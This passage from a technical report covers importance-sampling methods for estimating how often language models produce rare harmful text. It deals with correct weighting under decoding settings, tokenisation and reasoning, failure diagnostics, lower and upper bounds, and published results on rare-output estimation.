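A combined proposal gives up the single-pass scoring that the surrogate's own samples allow. The target model must generate the text token by token, and the surrogate must evaluate every candidate token along the way. On xLAM, Dang and colleagues measured these times relative to unconstrained generation:

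| Method | Relative time per token |
|---|---|
| LCD | 1.08 |
| GCD | 1.10 |
| P-GCD, 1,024 hidden states | 3.11 |
| P-GCD, 4,096 hidden states | 4.87 |
| P-GCD, 16,384 hidden states | 10.2 |

If time grows in proportion to the number of particles, P-GCD with the smallest HMM and four particles is faster than LCD with 16. It is also slightly more accurate, at 70.2% against 69.7%. P-GCD with the largest HMM and four particles reaches 70.5% but takes more than twice as long as LCD with 16. P-GCD also requires distilling the HMM once.

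Overhead can be much lower in some settings. Yidou-Weng and colleagues report that LTLA added only 14% to GPT-2's generation time when they used it to reduce toxic language. LTLA's encoder needs no extra pass of the language model, one HMM update covers all candidate tokens, and the method reuses stored backward values at every step. If a network instead produced a new HMM for every prefix, the backward recursion would have to run again after each token.

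The 14% figure is not directly comparable with Dang and colleagues' slowdowns because the language model, hardware and constraint were different. The toxicity experiment used a simple classifier instead of an automaton. LTLA's more context-sensitive lookahead should also make importance weights less variable, but the researchers evaluated it on text quality and toxicity and did not compute these weights.

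Even a large slowdown can be worthwhile when the event is rare. At θ = 0.0001, one naive draw has a relative variance of about 10,000, so a combined proposal that takes 4.87 times as long per draw is more efficient if its relative variance is below about 2,050. A good lookahead could bring the relative variance far below this limit, though in the timing example it was far above it.

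## Computing correct weights for a real language model

The weight formulas take p(x) as given, but an evaluator can easily compute the probability of x under a slightly different distribution, such as the same model at another temperature. The estimate then converges to the wrong value, and drawing more samples does not correct it.

### Temperature and truncation

At each position, a language model outputs a score, or *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. The decoder divides the logits by the temperature, exponentiates them and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the deployed system uses top-p truncation, the decoder then keeps only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches a chosen threshold, and rescales again. Correct weights must be calculated from these final probabilities.

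The following table shows how three tokens fare under different settings.

| Setting | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.783 | 0.196 | 0.022 |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.9 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5, top-p 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |

Suppose the model has this distribution at all 30 positions of a text, and the text has token 1 at every position. The text is then about 2,900 times as probable at temperature 0.5 as at temperature 1. If the deployed system runs at 0.5 and the evaluator scores at 1, the weight is too small by that factor. With top-p truncation, weights can also be too large, because untruncated scores give positive weight to texts the deployed system cannot generate.

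The evaluator cannot convert a finished p(x) from one temperature to another, because the rescaling factor at each position depends on the logits of all the tokens. It must compute the scores from the full logits under the deployed settings. The log-probabilities that generation software reports may not reflect those settings. According to an answer in the vLLM forum thread *How to get probs directly*, vLLM V1 computes them by default from the raw logits, before applying temperature or truncation. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same discrepancy in model training and concludes that the sampler must report the distribution from which it drew the token.

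The denominator can also be wrong if the software applies its own top-p setting after the evaluator has multiplied the target model's probabilities by the lookahead, because the samples then no longer come from the intended proposal. They may also miss texts that the target model can produce. The safe order is to apply the deployed settings first, then the lookahead, and then sample without further truncation.

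### The prompt, the end of the text and the length limit

The target model has to score each continuation after the exact prompt used in deployment, including any system prompt and the markers that chat software puts around messages. The surrogate's prompt matters less. Giving the HMM only the last few sentences changes its initial probabilities π and may make the weights vary more, but the estimate stays unbiased as long as the evaluator uses the same π to compute q(A), draw the samples and score them.

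Both models also need the same rules for where a text ends. Dang and colleagues pad every sequence to a fixed length. Suppose the limit is 30 tokens and a text stops after 12. Position 13 holds the end marker, whose probability is a factor of p(x). The remaining 17 positions hold padding, which must contribute a factor of 1 to p(x). If the evaluator feeds the padding to the language model as ordinary text and each padding token gets a probability of 0.5, the weight is about 131,000 times too small. If the HMM generates the padding token by token, however, q(x) must include those tokens' probabilities, because they are part of the distribution that produced the sample.

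A text that reaches the 30-token limit has no end marker, so p(x) is the product of its token probabilities. Multiplying by the probability of an end marker would instead give the probability that the model generates those tokens and then stops.

### Several token sequences for one string

A forbidden phrase is a string of characters, but the models work with tokens, and many token sequences can spell the same string. A tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, always chooses the same one, called the *canonical* tokenisation. A model generating text can produce any of the others. For example, *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (Geh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) notes that the Llama 2 tokeniser splits the word "Tokens" into "Tok" and "ens", but the vocabulary allows 52 ways of writing it, including the sequence "Tok", "en", "s".

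An event about text therefore contains every token sequence whose decoded text includes the phrase. To cover them all, the evaluator can build an automaton that reads characters, then trace each token's characters from each state to find where they lead. The resulting token automaton needs no extra states for a short phrase, is deterministic if the character automaton is, and recognises phrases that begin or end in the middle of a token. An automaton that accepts only the canonical spelling gives a lower bound on θ.

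The evaluator must then score the tokens exactly as the sampler drew them. Saving the samples as text and tokenising them again would replace any non-canonical sequence with the canonical one. This often makes no difference, because the canonical tokenisation usually holds nearly all of a string's probability. But Geh and colleagues found that for the string "Hypnopaturist", one non-canonical tokenisation held 99.48% of the probability and the canonical one 0.04%, so tokenising it again would make p(x) about 2,500 times too small. They also found that non-canonical sequences become more common as generated texts get longer. Most of the cases they examined were not in English, and many were code.

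If the surrogate and the target model use different tokenisers, they can split the same string into different tokens, so the weight has to compare probabilities of strings. For an HMM, the sum over all tokenisations of a string can be computed exactly. For a language model, Geh and colleagues prove that this sum is #P-hard, but importance sampling over tokenisations can estimate it. *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations* (2021) used a tokeniser with its own simple probability model as the proposal, and under that model the total over all tokenisations can be computed exactly. Replacing p(x) with an unbiased estimate keeps θ̂ unbiased but adds variance.

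*Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (Chirkova, Kruszewski et al., 2023) used importance sampling to measure how much probability the canonical tokenisation leaves out. The gap in log-likelihood was at most 0.5% in most cases, but larger for text with long, complex words. Even a 0.5% gap can matter because it is a percentage of the logarithm. For a text with a log-probability of −90 nats, the gap is 0.45 nats, which changes the probability by a factor of 1.6.

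### Hidden reasoning before the answer

Reasoning models write intermediate text before their answer, and the event often concerns only the answer. The probability of an answer y is a sum over every reasoning text u that could precede it:

p(y) = Σ p(u) × p(y | u).

This sum is as intractable as θ. Scoring the answer after an empty reasoning section, or after a single sampled one, gives a different quantity.

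One way to get an unbiased weight is to treat the reasoning and the answer as one continuation, with an automaton that ignores everything before the answer. But the mismatch between the surrogate and the language model then builds up over the reasoning too. At 0.03 nats per token, 1,000 tokens of reasoning add 30 nats, which multiplies the number of samples needed by about 10¹³.

A better option is to let the target model write the reasoning and use the surrogate only for the answer. The probability of the reasoning then cancels, and the estimate is

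θ̂ = (1/N) × Σ q(A | uᵢ) × p(yᵢ | uᵢ)/q(yᵢ | uᵢ),

where the target model draws uᵢ and the surrogate draws yᵢ within A. This works well if the event is about equally likely after most reasoning texts. If the phrase appears only after one reasoning text in a million, the evaluator still has to generate millions of them, as in naive sampling.

*Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (Chan and Cotterell, 2026) uses approximate weights in a system that tries to identify a hidden Python function by requesting its output for chosen inputs. A language model proposes 64 programs, and the system discards those that contradict an observed output. When the effective sample size falls below 4, the model proposes new programs from a prompt that includes all the examples so far. Each new program that fits the examples gets a weight equal to its probability under the original prompt divided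 by its probability under the new one. Both probabilities cover only the code and ignore the reasoning that precedes it and the sampling temperature. Chan and Cotterell accept this approximation because reasoning and a tuned temperature improve the programs.

A test on 100 problems with six language models compared these approximate weights with exact weights for the whole output and with uniform weights. Depending on the model, the approximate weights required 1.0 to 2.5 fewer input-output examples per problem than uniform weights. The approximate and exact weights differed by at most about 0.2 examples, and neither changed accuracy significantly.

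The researchers sampled at temperature 1 throughout the comparison, as exact weights require, so the experiment does not test the effect of ignoring temperature. Their weights also tolerate more error than those for θ. Each weight compares a model with itself under two prompts, and self-normalization cancels any error that all the weights share, whereas such an error would directly affect θ̂.

Chan and Cotterell also point out that closed commercial interfaces may not expose token log-probabilities. When they don't, the evaluator has to use naive sampling instead.

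### Events judged by a classifier

If a neural classifier decides which texts are harmful, q(A) can no longer be computed exactly, even for an HMM. Ahmed, Belem and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models*, explain that there is no known efficient way to extend a neural classifier's output for a prefix to a longer text. An automaton, by contrast, only has to update its state. The problem is intractable even for a single-neuron classifier.

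Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *TRACE Back from the Future*, make the calculation tractable by using a much simpler classifier. It assigns each token a fixed score g between 0 and 1 and multiplies the scores:

G(x) = g(x₁) × g(x₂) × … × g(xₙ).

For toxicity, they fit G to the probability that a text is *not* toxic, as measured by the Perspective API, a service that scores text. Insults get low scores and pull down the whole product. Because G is a product over tokens, its average under the HMM follows from a backward recursion. Let γₜ(z) be the expected product of the scores after position t, given hidden state z. Then γₙ(z) is 1 and

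γₜ(z) = Σ q(z′ | z) × [Σ q(x | z′) g(x)] × γₜ₊₁(z′),

where the outer sum runs over hidden states and the inner one over the vocabulary. One more step, with π(z) in place of the transition probabilities, gives S, the exact average of G over all the HMM's continuations.

But 1 − S is not a reliable estimate of θ, even if the HMM matches the language model perfectly. Weng and colleagues measured how well different classifiers reproduced the toxicity scores, and the factorised classifier had a cross-entropy loss of 0.386, compared with 0.007 for a neural network. They also sharpened the scores before fitting, which turns a non-toxicity score of 0.2 into about 0.00002.

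This crude classifier still works well for steering. In an experiment with GPT-2 large, the share of prompts with at least one toxic response among 25 fell from 25.4% to 2.6%. TRACE does not weight its samples, and it steers away from toxicity. An evaluator who wants to measure a rare harmful event can use the same recursion in the other direction, by drawing texts in proportion to q(x) × φ(x), where

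φ(x) = 1 − G(x) + ε

and ε is a small positive constant. The average of this tilt under the HMM is C = 1 − S + ε. To draw from the tilted distribution token by token, the evaluator replaces β in the earlier sampler with the expected tilt, which is 1 + ε − Gₜ × γₜ(z) if Gₜ is the product of the scores so far. The real classifier then judges each finished text, with k(x) = 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, and the estimate is

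θ̂ = C × (1/N) × Σ p(xᵢ) k(xᵢ)/(q(xᵢ) φ(xᵢ)).

The reweighted estimate has expected value Σ p(x) k(x), the probability that the target model writes a text that the real classifier considers harmful. Poor token scores increase the estimate's variance but do not bias it.

The constant ε is essential because a threat can consist entirely of ordinary words. Suppose the surrogate draws 30 tokens independently, each with a 1% chance of being an insult with a score of 0.2, and all other tokens score 1. Then S is 0.786. Without ε, the tilt is zero for any text without an insult, so the sampler never produces a politely worded threat and the estimate is too low. With ε = 0.05, about 14% of draws contain no insult, compared with 74% under the plain surrogate. The ratio p/q is multiplied by 5.3 for texts with no insult and by 0.31 for texts with one. A larger ε limits the weights of unexpected harmful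 texts but makes more of the draws harmless.

Reweighting does not correct the real classifier's mistakes. If one text in 10,000 is harmful and the classifier catches every harmful text but also flags 0.1% of harmless ones, the estimate approaches 0.0011, eleven times the true probability. The evaluator can have people check a sample of the flagged texts and use the importance weights to estimate what share of the flagged probability comes from harmful texts. To account for harmful texts that the classifier misses, the evaluator needs to check unflagged draws separately.

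### Texts with several accepting paths

With a nondeterministic automaton, the evaluator must divide each ratio by the text's number of accepting paths. Suppose the automaton has a separate path for each place where the phrase occurs. Without the division, the estimate converges to the expected number of occurrences instead of the probability of at least one. If the target model gets stuck in a loop and writes the phrase ten times in one continuation out of 1,000, and never writes it in the others, the estimate converges to 0.01 instead of 0.001.

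To count the paths, the evaluator starts with a count of 1 at the start state. For each token, it moves every state's count along all the edges that the token allows and adds counts that arrive at the same state. The final total over accepting states is the number of paths. If the evaluator instead multiplies the next-token probabilities that the sampler used, as with Dang and colleagues' P-GCD proposal, the product already reflects the number of paths, so dividing by the count would be a mistake.

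### Numerical precision and software differences

At an average of 3 nats per token, a 100-token text has a probability of about 10⁻¹³⁰, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. The evaluator should therefore add log-probabilities instead of multiplying probabilities. If ℓᵢ = log p(xᵢ) − log q(xᵢ) and m is the largest of these values, then

log θ̂ = log q(A) + m + log[(1/N) × Σ exp(ℓᵢ − m)].

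Subtracting m keeps the largest term at 1, so the sum can neither overflow nor vanish.

Even with the right settings, two programs can compute different probabilities from the same model. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this to differences in low-level code, numerical precision and the order in which the programs add numbers. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compared generation and training software running Qwen3-8B and found clear differences in token log-probabilities, and in some cases a different most probable token.

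Small differences in per-token log-probabilities can add up over a text. If the scoring program's log-probabilities are consistently 0.01 nats too high, the weight of a 30-token text is 35% too large, whereas independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.01 nats typically change the weight by only about 5%. With top-p truncation, a small difference can also push a token across the cutoff and change its probability to or from zero. Scoring with the same program and numerical precision as in deployment reduces these errors. Researchers who train models with reinforcement learning often cap the correction for each token, but doing so here would bias θ̂.

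### Two checks on the implementation

The first check uses an event that contains every continuation. Both θ and q(A) are then 1, so the average of p(x)/q(x) over unrestricted draws from the surrogate must approach 1. This check can reveal faulty padding, truncating without rescaling, or using the joint probability of the text and hidden path instead of q(x). In the three-token example, forgetting to rescale after top-p truncation leaves token probabilities that sum to 0.9 at each position, so the average approaches 0.9³ ≈ 0.73.

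The evaluator should run this check on very short texts. With a mismatch of 0.7 nats per token, the e^K minimum for three tokens is about 8 draws. For long texts, the minimum can exceed a billion draws, so even a correct program will typically give an average far below 1. The check also cannot detect a wrong temperature or prompt, because the probabilities sum to 1 under any settings.

The second check compares the reweighted estimate with naive sampling on a common event. The naive samples should come from the deployed system, not the scoring program, so that the comparison can reveal wrong settings. If θ is about 0.2, 10,000 naive draws give a relative standard error of 2%. If the reweighted estimate is equally precise, a difference of more than about 6% suggests an error. A common phrase of several tokens is a good choice because it also tests the automaton and the tokenisation. Even if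 the two estimates agree on a common event, the reweighted estimate may still miss continuations for a rare one.

If the two estimates disagree, the evaluator can repeat the comparison with one-token continuations. The deployed system's token frequencies should then match the probabilities the scoring program computes. Any difference suggests a mismatch in the prompt, the decoding settings or the software.

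## Detecting a failed estimate and stating bounds

A program can compute every weight correctly and still give an estimate that is too low in most runs. This happens when the surrogate almost never generates a continuation that the target model generates comparatively often. A small change to the worked example with three continuations can cause this.

### An unbiased estimate that is usually too low

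The target model's probabilities stay at 0.006, 0.003 and 0.001, so θ is still 0.01. The surrogate still gives continuations 2 and 3 probabilities of 0.002 and 0.001, but now gives continuation 1 only 0.00001, so q(A) is 0.00301. Continuation 1 accounts for 60% of θ, but only one in 301 of the surrogate's draws within A produces it. Its ratio p/q is 600, compared with 1.5 and 1 for continuations 2 and 3.

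The relative variance of one draw rises from 0.175 to 107.5. Reaching a 10% standard error now takes about 10,750 draws instead of 18, more than the 9,900 required by naive sampling.

With 100 draws, about 72% of runs never produce continuation 1. These runs average only the ratios 1.5 and 1, which gives an estimate of about 0.004. Another 24% produce it once and give about 0.022, and the remaining 4% give 0.04 or more. The estimates average exactly 0.01 over all runs, but no single run comes close to that value.

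The surrogate's uncorrected answer is 70% too low. Reweighting takes about 220 draws to get its root mean squared error below 70%, and even then 48% of runs never draw continuation 1.

If the surrogate gives continuation 1 a probability of 0.00000001, 99.97% of runs with 100 draws give an estimate of about 0.004. Roughly one run in 3,000 draws continuation 1 and gives an estimate of about 18, even though a probability cannot exceed 1. The estimator is unbiased only because its average includes these rare, impossibly large values.

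The sample size rules offer little protection. In the version with 0.00001, the minimum e^K is about 16, and 100 draws are well above it. The stricter criterion of Beh and colleagues requires N to be much larger than the ratio p(x | A)/q(x | A), which is 181 for continuation 1, so 100 draws are too few. But an evaluator who has never seen continuation 1 cannot calculate e^K or this ratio.

### Diagnostics computed from the weights

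The next table compares typical runs of 100 draws from the version with 0.00001.

| Quantity | Continuation 1 missed | Continuation 1 drawn once |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of θ | 0.004 | 0.022 |
| Estimated relative standard error | 1.8% | 81% |
| Effective sample size | 97 | 1.5 |
| Largest weight's share of the total | 1.1% | 82% |

Every diagnostic looks good in the run that missed most of θ and bad in the run that found it. The estimated standard error gives the first run a 95% confidence interval of about 0.0039 to 0.0042.

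A small estimated variance is necessary for convergence but not sufficient. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that for any tolerance, there is a sample size at which the estimated variance is very likely to fall below it, and the same size works however different the two distributions are. Their upper bound on this size is about 10³⁰³ for a tolerance of 0.1, so the theorem shows the weakness only in principle. But they also show it at realistic sizes. In their example with 100 coin tosses, the estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small at every sample size up to a million, including those where the actual error was large.

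The effective sample size also depends only on how much the observed weights vary, so it contains the same information in another form. A low value is a clear warning, but a high value may only mean that the sample missed the important continuations. An evaluator should not discard runs with a low effective sample size. In the example, that would remove exactly the runs that found continuation 1, and the remaining estimates would average 0.004.

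Chatterjee and Diaconis propose averaging the largest weight's share of the total over repeated runs, and accepting the sample size if this average is below a threshold such as 0.01. In the coin example, this test detected the lack of convergence in small samples. In our example, the average share over many runs of 100 draws is about 0.22, which reveals the problem even though most individual runs look fine. But 20 runs of 100 draws take as much computation as one run of 2,000, which would miss continuation 1 only about 0.1% of the time, so repetition finds little that a larger sample would not.

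The paper also describes a case in which its diagnostic fails. Suppose a proposal draws uniformly from a million items, while the target puts half of its probability on one of them and spreads the rest evenly over the others. With 1,000 draws, the chance of missing that item is 99.9%. If it is missed, all the weights are equal, so the largest share of the total weight is 0.001 and the effective sample size is 1,000, but the estimate is half the true value.

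In *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2024) fit a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model for the upper tail of a distribution, to the largest 20% of the N weights or the largest 3√N, whichever is fewer. The fitted shape parameter, k̂, measures how heavy the tail is. A distribution with a shape above 0.5 has infinite variance. They recommend a warning when k̂ exceeds 0.7, or 1 − 1/log₁₀ N for samples smaller than about 2,000. Their method needs roughly 10^(1/(1−k̂)) draws, which is 100 for k̂ = 0.5, about 2,200 for 0.7 and ten billion for 0.9.

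The k̂ diagnostic can be useful even though texts of limited length cannot have infinite weights. The researchers drew 10,000 samples from a proposal with bounded weights and increased the number of dimensions from 1 to 1,024. By 128 dimensions, only a few draws had non-negligible weights, and k̂ rose past the warning level as the dimension grew. The largest possible weight was so far above any in the sample that the weights behaved as if they had no limit. Long texts with a small mismatch at each token are similar. An earlier version of *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry, 2015) found that the effective sample size was highly unreliable for ordinary importance sampling when k̂ was above 0.5, so it makes sense to check k̂ first.

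The full method also replaces the largest weights with values from the fitted distribution. This makes the estimate more stable but biased, so an evaluator who needs an unbiased θ̂ should compute k̂ and leave the weights unchanged.

A tail fit cannot detect a tail that does not show up in the sample. In the run that missed continuation 1, for example, the 20 largest weights are identical. Vehtari and colleagues acknowledge that such cases are possible, but say they have encountered them in their applications only with very small samples. They may be more common with language models. In the earlier example of a phrase that follows almost only "Sure, here is", the weights can look harmless until the sample includes a text with that opening.

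### Checks that use other samples

An evaluator can check an estimate by repeating it with a different proposal. In the example, a second surrogate that gives continuation 1 a probability of 0.002 would produce an estimate near 0.01, and the evaluator would see the problem because the first estimate was 0.004. When two estimates differ widely, the evaluator should suspect the lower one first, since an unbiased estimate that is never negative can exceed ten times θ in at most 10% of runs but can be ten times too low in almost all of them.

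Agreement is weaker evidence, as it is for two surrogates' uncorrected answers, because the proposals may miss the same sequences. For example, the combined proposal and the surrogate's own draws use the same HMM.

The most informative check uses continuations in A sampled from the target model. The evaluator scores them under both models and compares their ratios p/q with those in the surrogate's sample. In the example, continuation 1 makes up 60% of the target model's hits, and its ratio of 600 is far above the 1.5 found in the failed run. Five independent hits would include continuation 1 with 99% probability.

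If all the hits have ordinary ratios, the check limits how much the surrogate can be missing. If continuations with unusually high ratios make up a share s of θ, the chance that k hits include none of them is (1 − s)^k. With five hits, the evaluator can rule out a share above 45% at 95% confidence, and with 30 hits, a share above about 10%.

Collecting five hits takes about 500 naive draws if θ is 0.01, and about five million if θ is one in a million. The evaluator may find hits more easily in the distillation samples, in logs of the deployed system or in the results of earlier attempts to provoke the model, and then score them as continuations of the prompt of interest. These texts do not follow p(x | A), so their ratios can reveal a gap, but ordinary ratios do not rule one out.

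A single text can sometimes refute an estimate. The target model gives continuation 1 a probability of 0.006, so θ cannot be below that, and the failed run's confidence interval of 0.0039 to 0.0042 must be wrong. This check rarely works for long texts because each one has a tiny probability.

### Defensive mixtures

A *defensive mixture* limits the damage that a bad surrogate can do. The evaluator draws a share a of the samples from the target model and the rest from the surrogate within A, which gives the proposal

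r(x) = a × p(x) + (1 − a) × q(x | A).

The weight is p(x)/r(x) for a continuation in A and zero for any other. The denominator contains both terms, whichever model wrote the text. Since r(x) is at least a × p(x), no weight can exceed 1/a. The average squared weight is then at most θ/a, and dividing by θ² and subtracting 1 gives

relative variance of one draw ≤ 1/(aθ) − 1.

The following table gives the exact relative variance per draw for three versions of the surrogate.

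| Surrogate's probability for continuation 1 | Surrogate within A | Mixture, a = 0.1 | Mixture, a = 0.5 | Naive sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.175 | 0.304 | 1.32 | 99 |
| 0.00001 | 107.5 | 99.5 | 76.6 | 99 |
| 0.00000001 | 108,000 | 596 | 119 | 99 |

With a good surrogate, a 10% share adds little variance. With the worst surrogate, it reduces the variance by a factor of about 180, although naive sampling is still six times better. A larger share gives more protection but wastes more draws if the surrogate is good.

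The protection has little practical value for very rare events. If θ is one in a million and a is 0.1, the bound on the relative variance is ten million. A sample of 10,000 contains about 1,000 draws from the target model, and these will almost certainly include no hits. The sample therefore still omits any hits that the surrogate misses, and the estimate is still too low.

### The surrogate's exact probability as a control variate

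A *control variate* is a quantity with a known average that fluctuates together with the estimate. For draws from the mixture, the evaluator can use g(x) = q(x | A)/r(x) inside A and zero outside. Its average is exactly 1, because the surrogate's probabilities within A add up to 1. If the observed average of g is above 1, the sample happens to contain too many of the surrogate's typical continuations, and the evaluator can correct for that:

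corrected estimate = average of the weights − c × (average of g − 1).

This is unbiased for any constant c that the evaluator fixes in advance. Setting c to q(A) turns it into

q(A) + average of (p(x) − q(x))/r(x),

where draws outside A count as zero. The evaluator starts from the surrogate's exact answer and uses the samples only to estimate its error.

With the good surrogate and a = 0.1, this lowers the relative variance from 0.304 to 0.221. When the surrogate has roughly the right proportions within A, a value of c near θ works better. Setting c to 0.01 lowers the variance to 0.194, close to the 0.175 of the surrogate alone. For a = 0.5, the variance falls from 1.32 to 0.346. The evaluator does not know θ but can estimate it roughly from a separate pilot sample.

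The correction thus removes most of the variance that the defensive mixture adds, but it does not help with a missed continuation. For the surrogate that gives continuation 1 a probability of 0.00001, the variance stays at about 99.5 with a = 0.1 and c = 0.01. The correction also has no effect if all the draws come from the surrogate within A, because g is then always 1.

Chatterjee and Diaconis call Owen and Zhou's similar combination of mixtures and control variates attractive and practical, but caution that a later version, which adapts the proposal to earlier draws, relies on the estimated variance. An evaluator who uses the estimated variance to tune a or c may trust a surrogate because the sample missed the surrogate's worst errors.

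### Lower bounds from the weights

An evaluator can state a valid lower bound on θ even if the standard error is unreliable. The estimate θ̂ is never negative and its average is θ, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds 20θ with a probability of at most 5%. This makes θ̂/20 a 95% lower bound on θ. *Studies in Lower Bounding Probability of Evidence using the Markov Inequality* (Gogate, Bidyuk and Dechter, 2012) uses this argument for Bayesian networks and notes that it holds for any number of samples.

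The bound holds even when the proposal is poor, including when the surrogate cannot produce some continuations in A and the average of θ̂ is therefore below θ. It also applies to the resampled estimates of sequential Monte Carlo, which are unbiased and never negative. It does not apply to estimates that use smoothed weights, or to estimates with a control variate, which can be negative.

Dividing by 20 is a heavy price, though. The run that missed continuation 1 gives a lower bound of only 0.0002. Gogate and colleagues describe several ways to do better:

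- **The minimum of several runs.** The chance that k independent estimates all exceed α × θ is at most 1/αᵏ. For five runs and 95% confidence, α is 1.82, so the evaluator divides the smallest estimate by 1.82. Five runs of 100 draws in the example almost always give a bound of about 0.0022.
- **The product of the weights.** Each weight divided by θ has an average of 1, so the running product of these ratios has an average of 1 at every step. The chance that it ever exceeds 20 is at most 5%. The largest value of (w₁ × … × wᵢ/20)^(1/i) over all i up to N is therefore a 95% lower bound. In the failed run it is about 0.0038.
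- **The largest weight.** For N draws, the evaluator divides the largest weight by 1/(1 − 0.95^(1/N)), which is about 19.5 × N. The average of the weights is at least the largest weight divided by N, so this improves on the simple rule by at most 3%.

The product rule works well in the example because its bound approaches the geometric mean of the weights as N grows. That mean equals θ × exp(−KL(q(x | A), p(x | A))). The KL divergence here is an average over the surrogate's draws instead of the target model's, so a continuation that the surrogate almost never generates has little effect on the divergence. In the example the divergence is 0.91 nats, so the bound approaches 40% of θ. Once θ̂ has converged, the product rule gives a higher lower bound than dividing θ̂ by 20 if the divergence is below about 3 nats.

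A single zero weight makes the running product zero from then on, so the product rule is unsuitable for a defensive mixture, where most draws from the target model fall outside A. The evaluator also has to choose a rule before looking at the results, because picking the highest of several bounds raises the chance of an error above 5%.

### Adding up known continuations

A lower bound can also hold with certainty. If B is any set of distinct continuations in A, then θ is at least p(B), the sum of their probabilities under the target model. Boyd and colleagues find such a set by running beam search on their masked version of the target model, which keeps the search within A.

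The search can also repair the failure in the example, because it looks for continuations that are likely under the target model. Suppose it finds continuation 1. The evaluator then counts that continuation's probability of 0.006 exactly and uses the surrogate only to estimate the rest of A. To do this, it discards any draw in B and replaces q(A) with q(A) − q(B). The remaining ratios are 1.5 and 1, so 100 draws give an estimate of 0.01 with a standard error of about 0.7%.

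Boyd and colleagues tested a hybrid of this kind that used masked sampling for the remainder. They used recurrent neural networks trained on product reviews, online course activity, app use and the works of Shakespeare, and estimated when a given item would next appear, 3 to 11 steps ahead. With the same amount of computation, the hybrid had a lower median error than either search or sampling alone. They note that this improvement is not guaranteed, because removing the known sequences can increase the variance of the rest.

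Search is least useful when the event's probability is spread over many continuations. In one experiment, Boyd and colleagues raised the temperature of a model of app use, which made its predictions more uniform. Beam search's error approached 100%, while sampling's error approached zero.

They also prove a limit on how much the search can miss. Let r be the masked proposal. Its rescaling can only raise the probabilities of the permitted tokens, so r(x) is at least p(x) for every x in A. The missing probability is therefore

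θ − p(B) = p(A outside B) ≤ r(A outside B) = 1 − r(B).

The share r(B) is the *coverage* of the search. Together with p(B), it gives an upper bound on θ with no sampling error: θ ≤ p(B) + 1 − r(B).

This bound is too loose for rare events. Coverage of 99% leaves a gap of up to 0.01, and showing that θ is below one in a million would require coverage above 99.9999%. The true gap is often much smaller than the bound. Boyd and colleagues tried a search that continues until it reaches a chosen coverage, but left it out of their results because the number of sequences grew exponentially with length.

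The surrogate's probabilities cannot replace r in this argument, because q(x | A) may be smaller than p(x). In the example, continuations 2 and 3 have a total probability of 0.004 and make up 99.67% of the surrogate's draws within A. Treating that share as coverage would give an upper bound of 0.0073, below the true value of 0.01.

### Upper bounds

The surrogate's samples alone cannot give a useful upper bound. Consider two target models that assign the same probability to every continuation in A except one, which the surrogate draws once in a trillion samples. The first model gives that continuation almost no probability and has θ = 0.01. The second gives it probability 0.49, taken from texts outside A, and has θ = 0.5. In practically every run, the evaluator sees the same samples and weights for both models, so any upper bound that is valid for the second must also be at least 0.5 for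 the first.

An upper bound needs some guarantee about continuations that are not in the sample. If the evaluator could prove that p(x) ≤ M × q(x) for every x in A, summing over A would give

θ ≤ M × q(A).

For the good surrogate in the example, M is 3 and the bound is 0.015. But sampling cannot establish M. The largest ratio in the failed run is 1.5, which would give a false bound of 0.0045. A theoretical limit on the ratio is easy to derive but far too large. If the surrogate gives every token a probability of at least one in a million at each step, the ratio is at most 10⁶ per token, or 10¹⁸⁰ for 30 tokens.

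A defensive mixture provides a guarantee because the target model generates a fraction a of the N draws. If none of these roughly aN texts belongs to A, then θ is at most about 3/(aN) with 95% confidence, because an event with probability 3/n has about a 5% chance of never occurring in n draws. With a = 0.1 and N = 10,000, the bound is 0.003.

More draws from the surrogate do not tighten this bound. Knowing that no weight exceeds 1/a is not enough either, because a weight of 1/a could occur with probability 3/N per draw and still be absent from 5% of samples of N draws. Such a weight would add 3/(aN) to θ, so an upper bound based only on the 1/a limit must exceed the estimate by about that much, even if all the observed weights are small. To show by sampling that θ is below one in a million, an evaluator needs about three million draws from the target model without a hit, as many as naive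 sampling takes.

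## Measured results on rare harmful outputs

Most researchers who have applied reweighting to estimate how often a language model produces unwanted text used another neural network as the proposal. No published test appears to have used an HMM, or any other probabilistic circuit, as a proposal for estimating the probability of harmful text. The closest work, Dang and colleagues' constrained generation and the TRACE experiments on toxicity, measured the quality of the generated text rather than the error of an estimated probability. The neural results show how much reweighting can save in practice and provide a baseline for an HMM proposal.

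### Rare outputs on random prompts

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated the probability that a model outputs a given target token on a random prompt, when it always outputs its most probable token. They used small transformers with one, two and four layers, and drew prompts of 21 to 34 tokens from eight distributions with independent tokens, such as random hexadecimal characters or pieces of Spanish words. For most combinations of model and distribution, they tested 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could run the model about 65,000 times, and the reference values came from 4.3 billion random prompts.

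Two of the methods were forms of importance sampling. The first made certain tokens more likely at each position of the prompt, independently of the other positions. The second used a random walk through the space of prompts, so its choice of one token could depend on the rest. A third method, activation extrapolation, fitted a distribution to the model's internal activations and extended it into the tail, without searching for prompts that trigger the target.

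Wu and Hilton measured errors with the Itakura–Saito loss,

θ/θ̂ − ln(θ/θ̂) − 1.

An estimate that is ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one that is ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. The average losses were:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Activation extrapolation | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, independent tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
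| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

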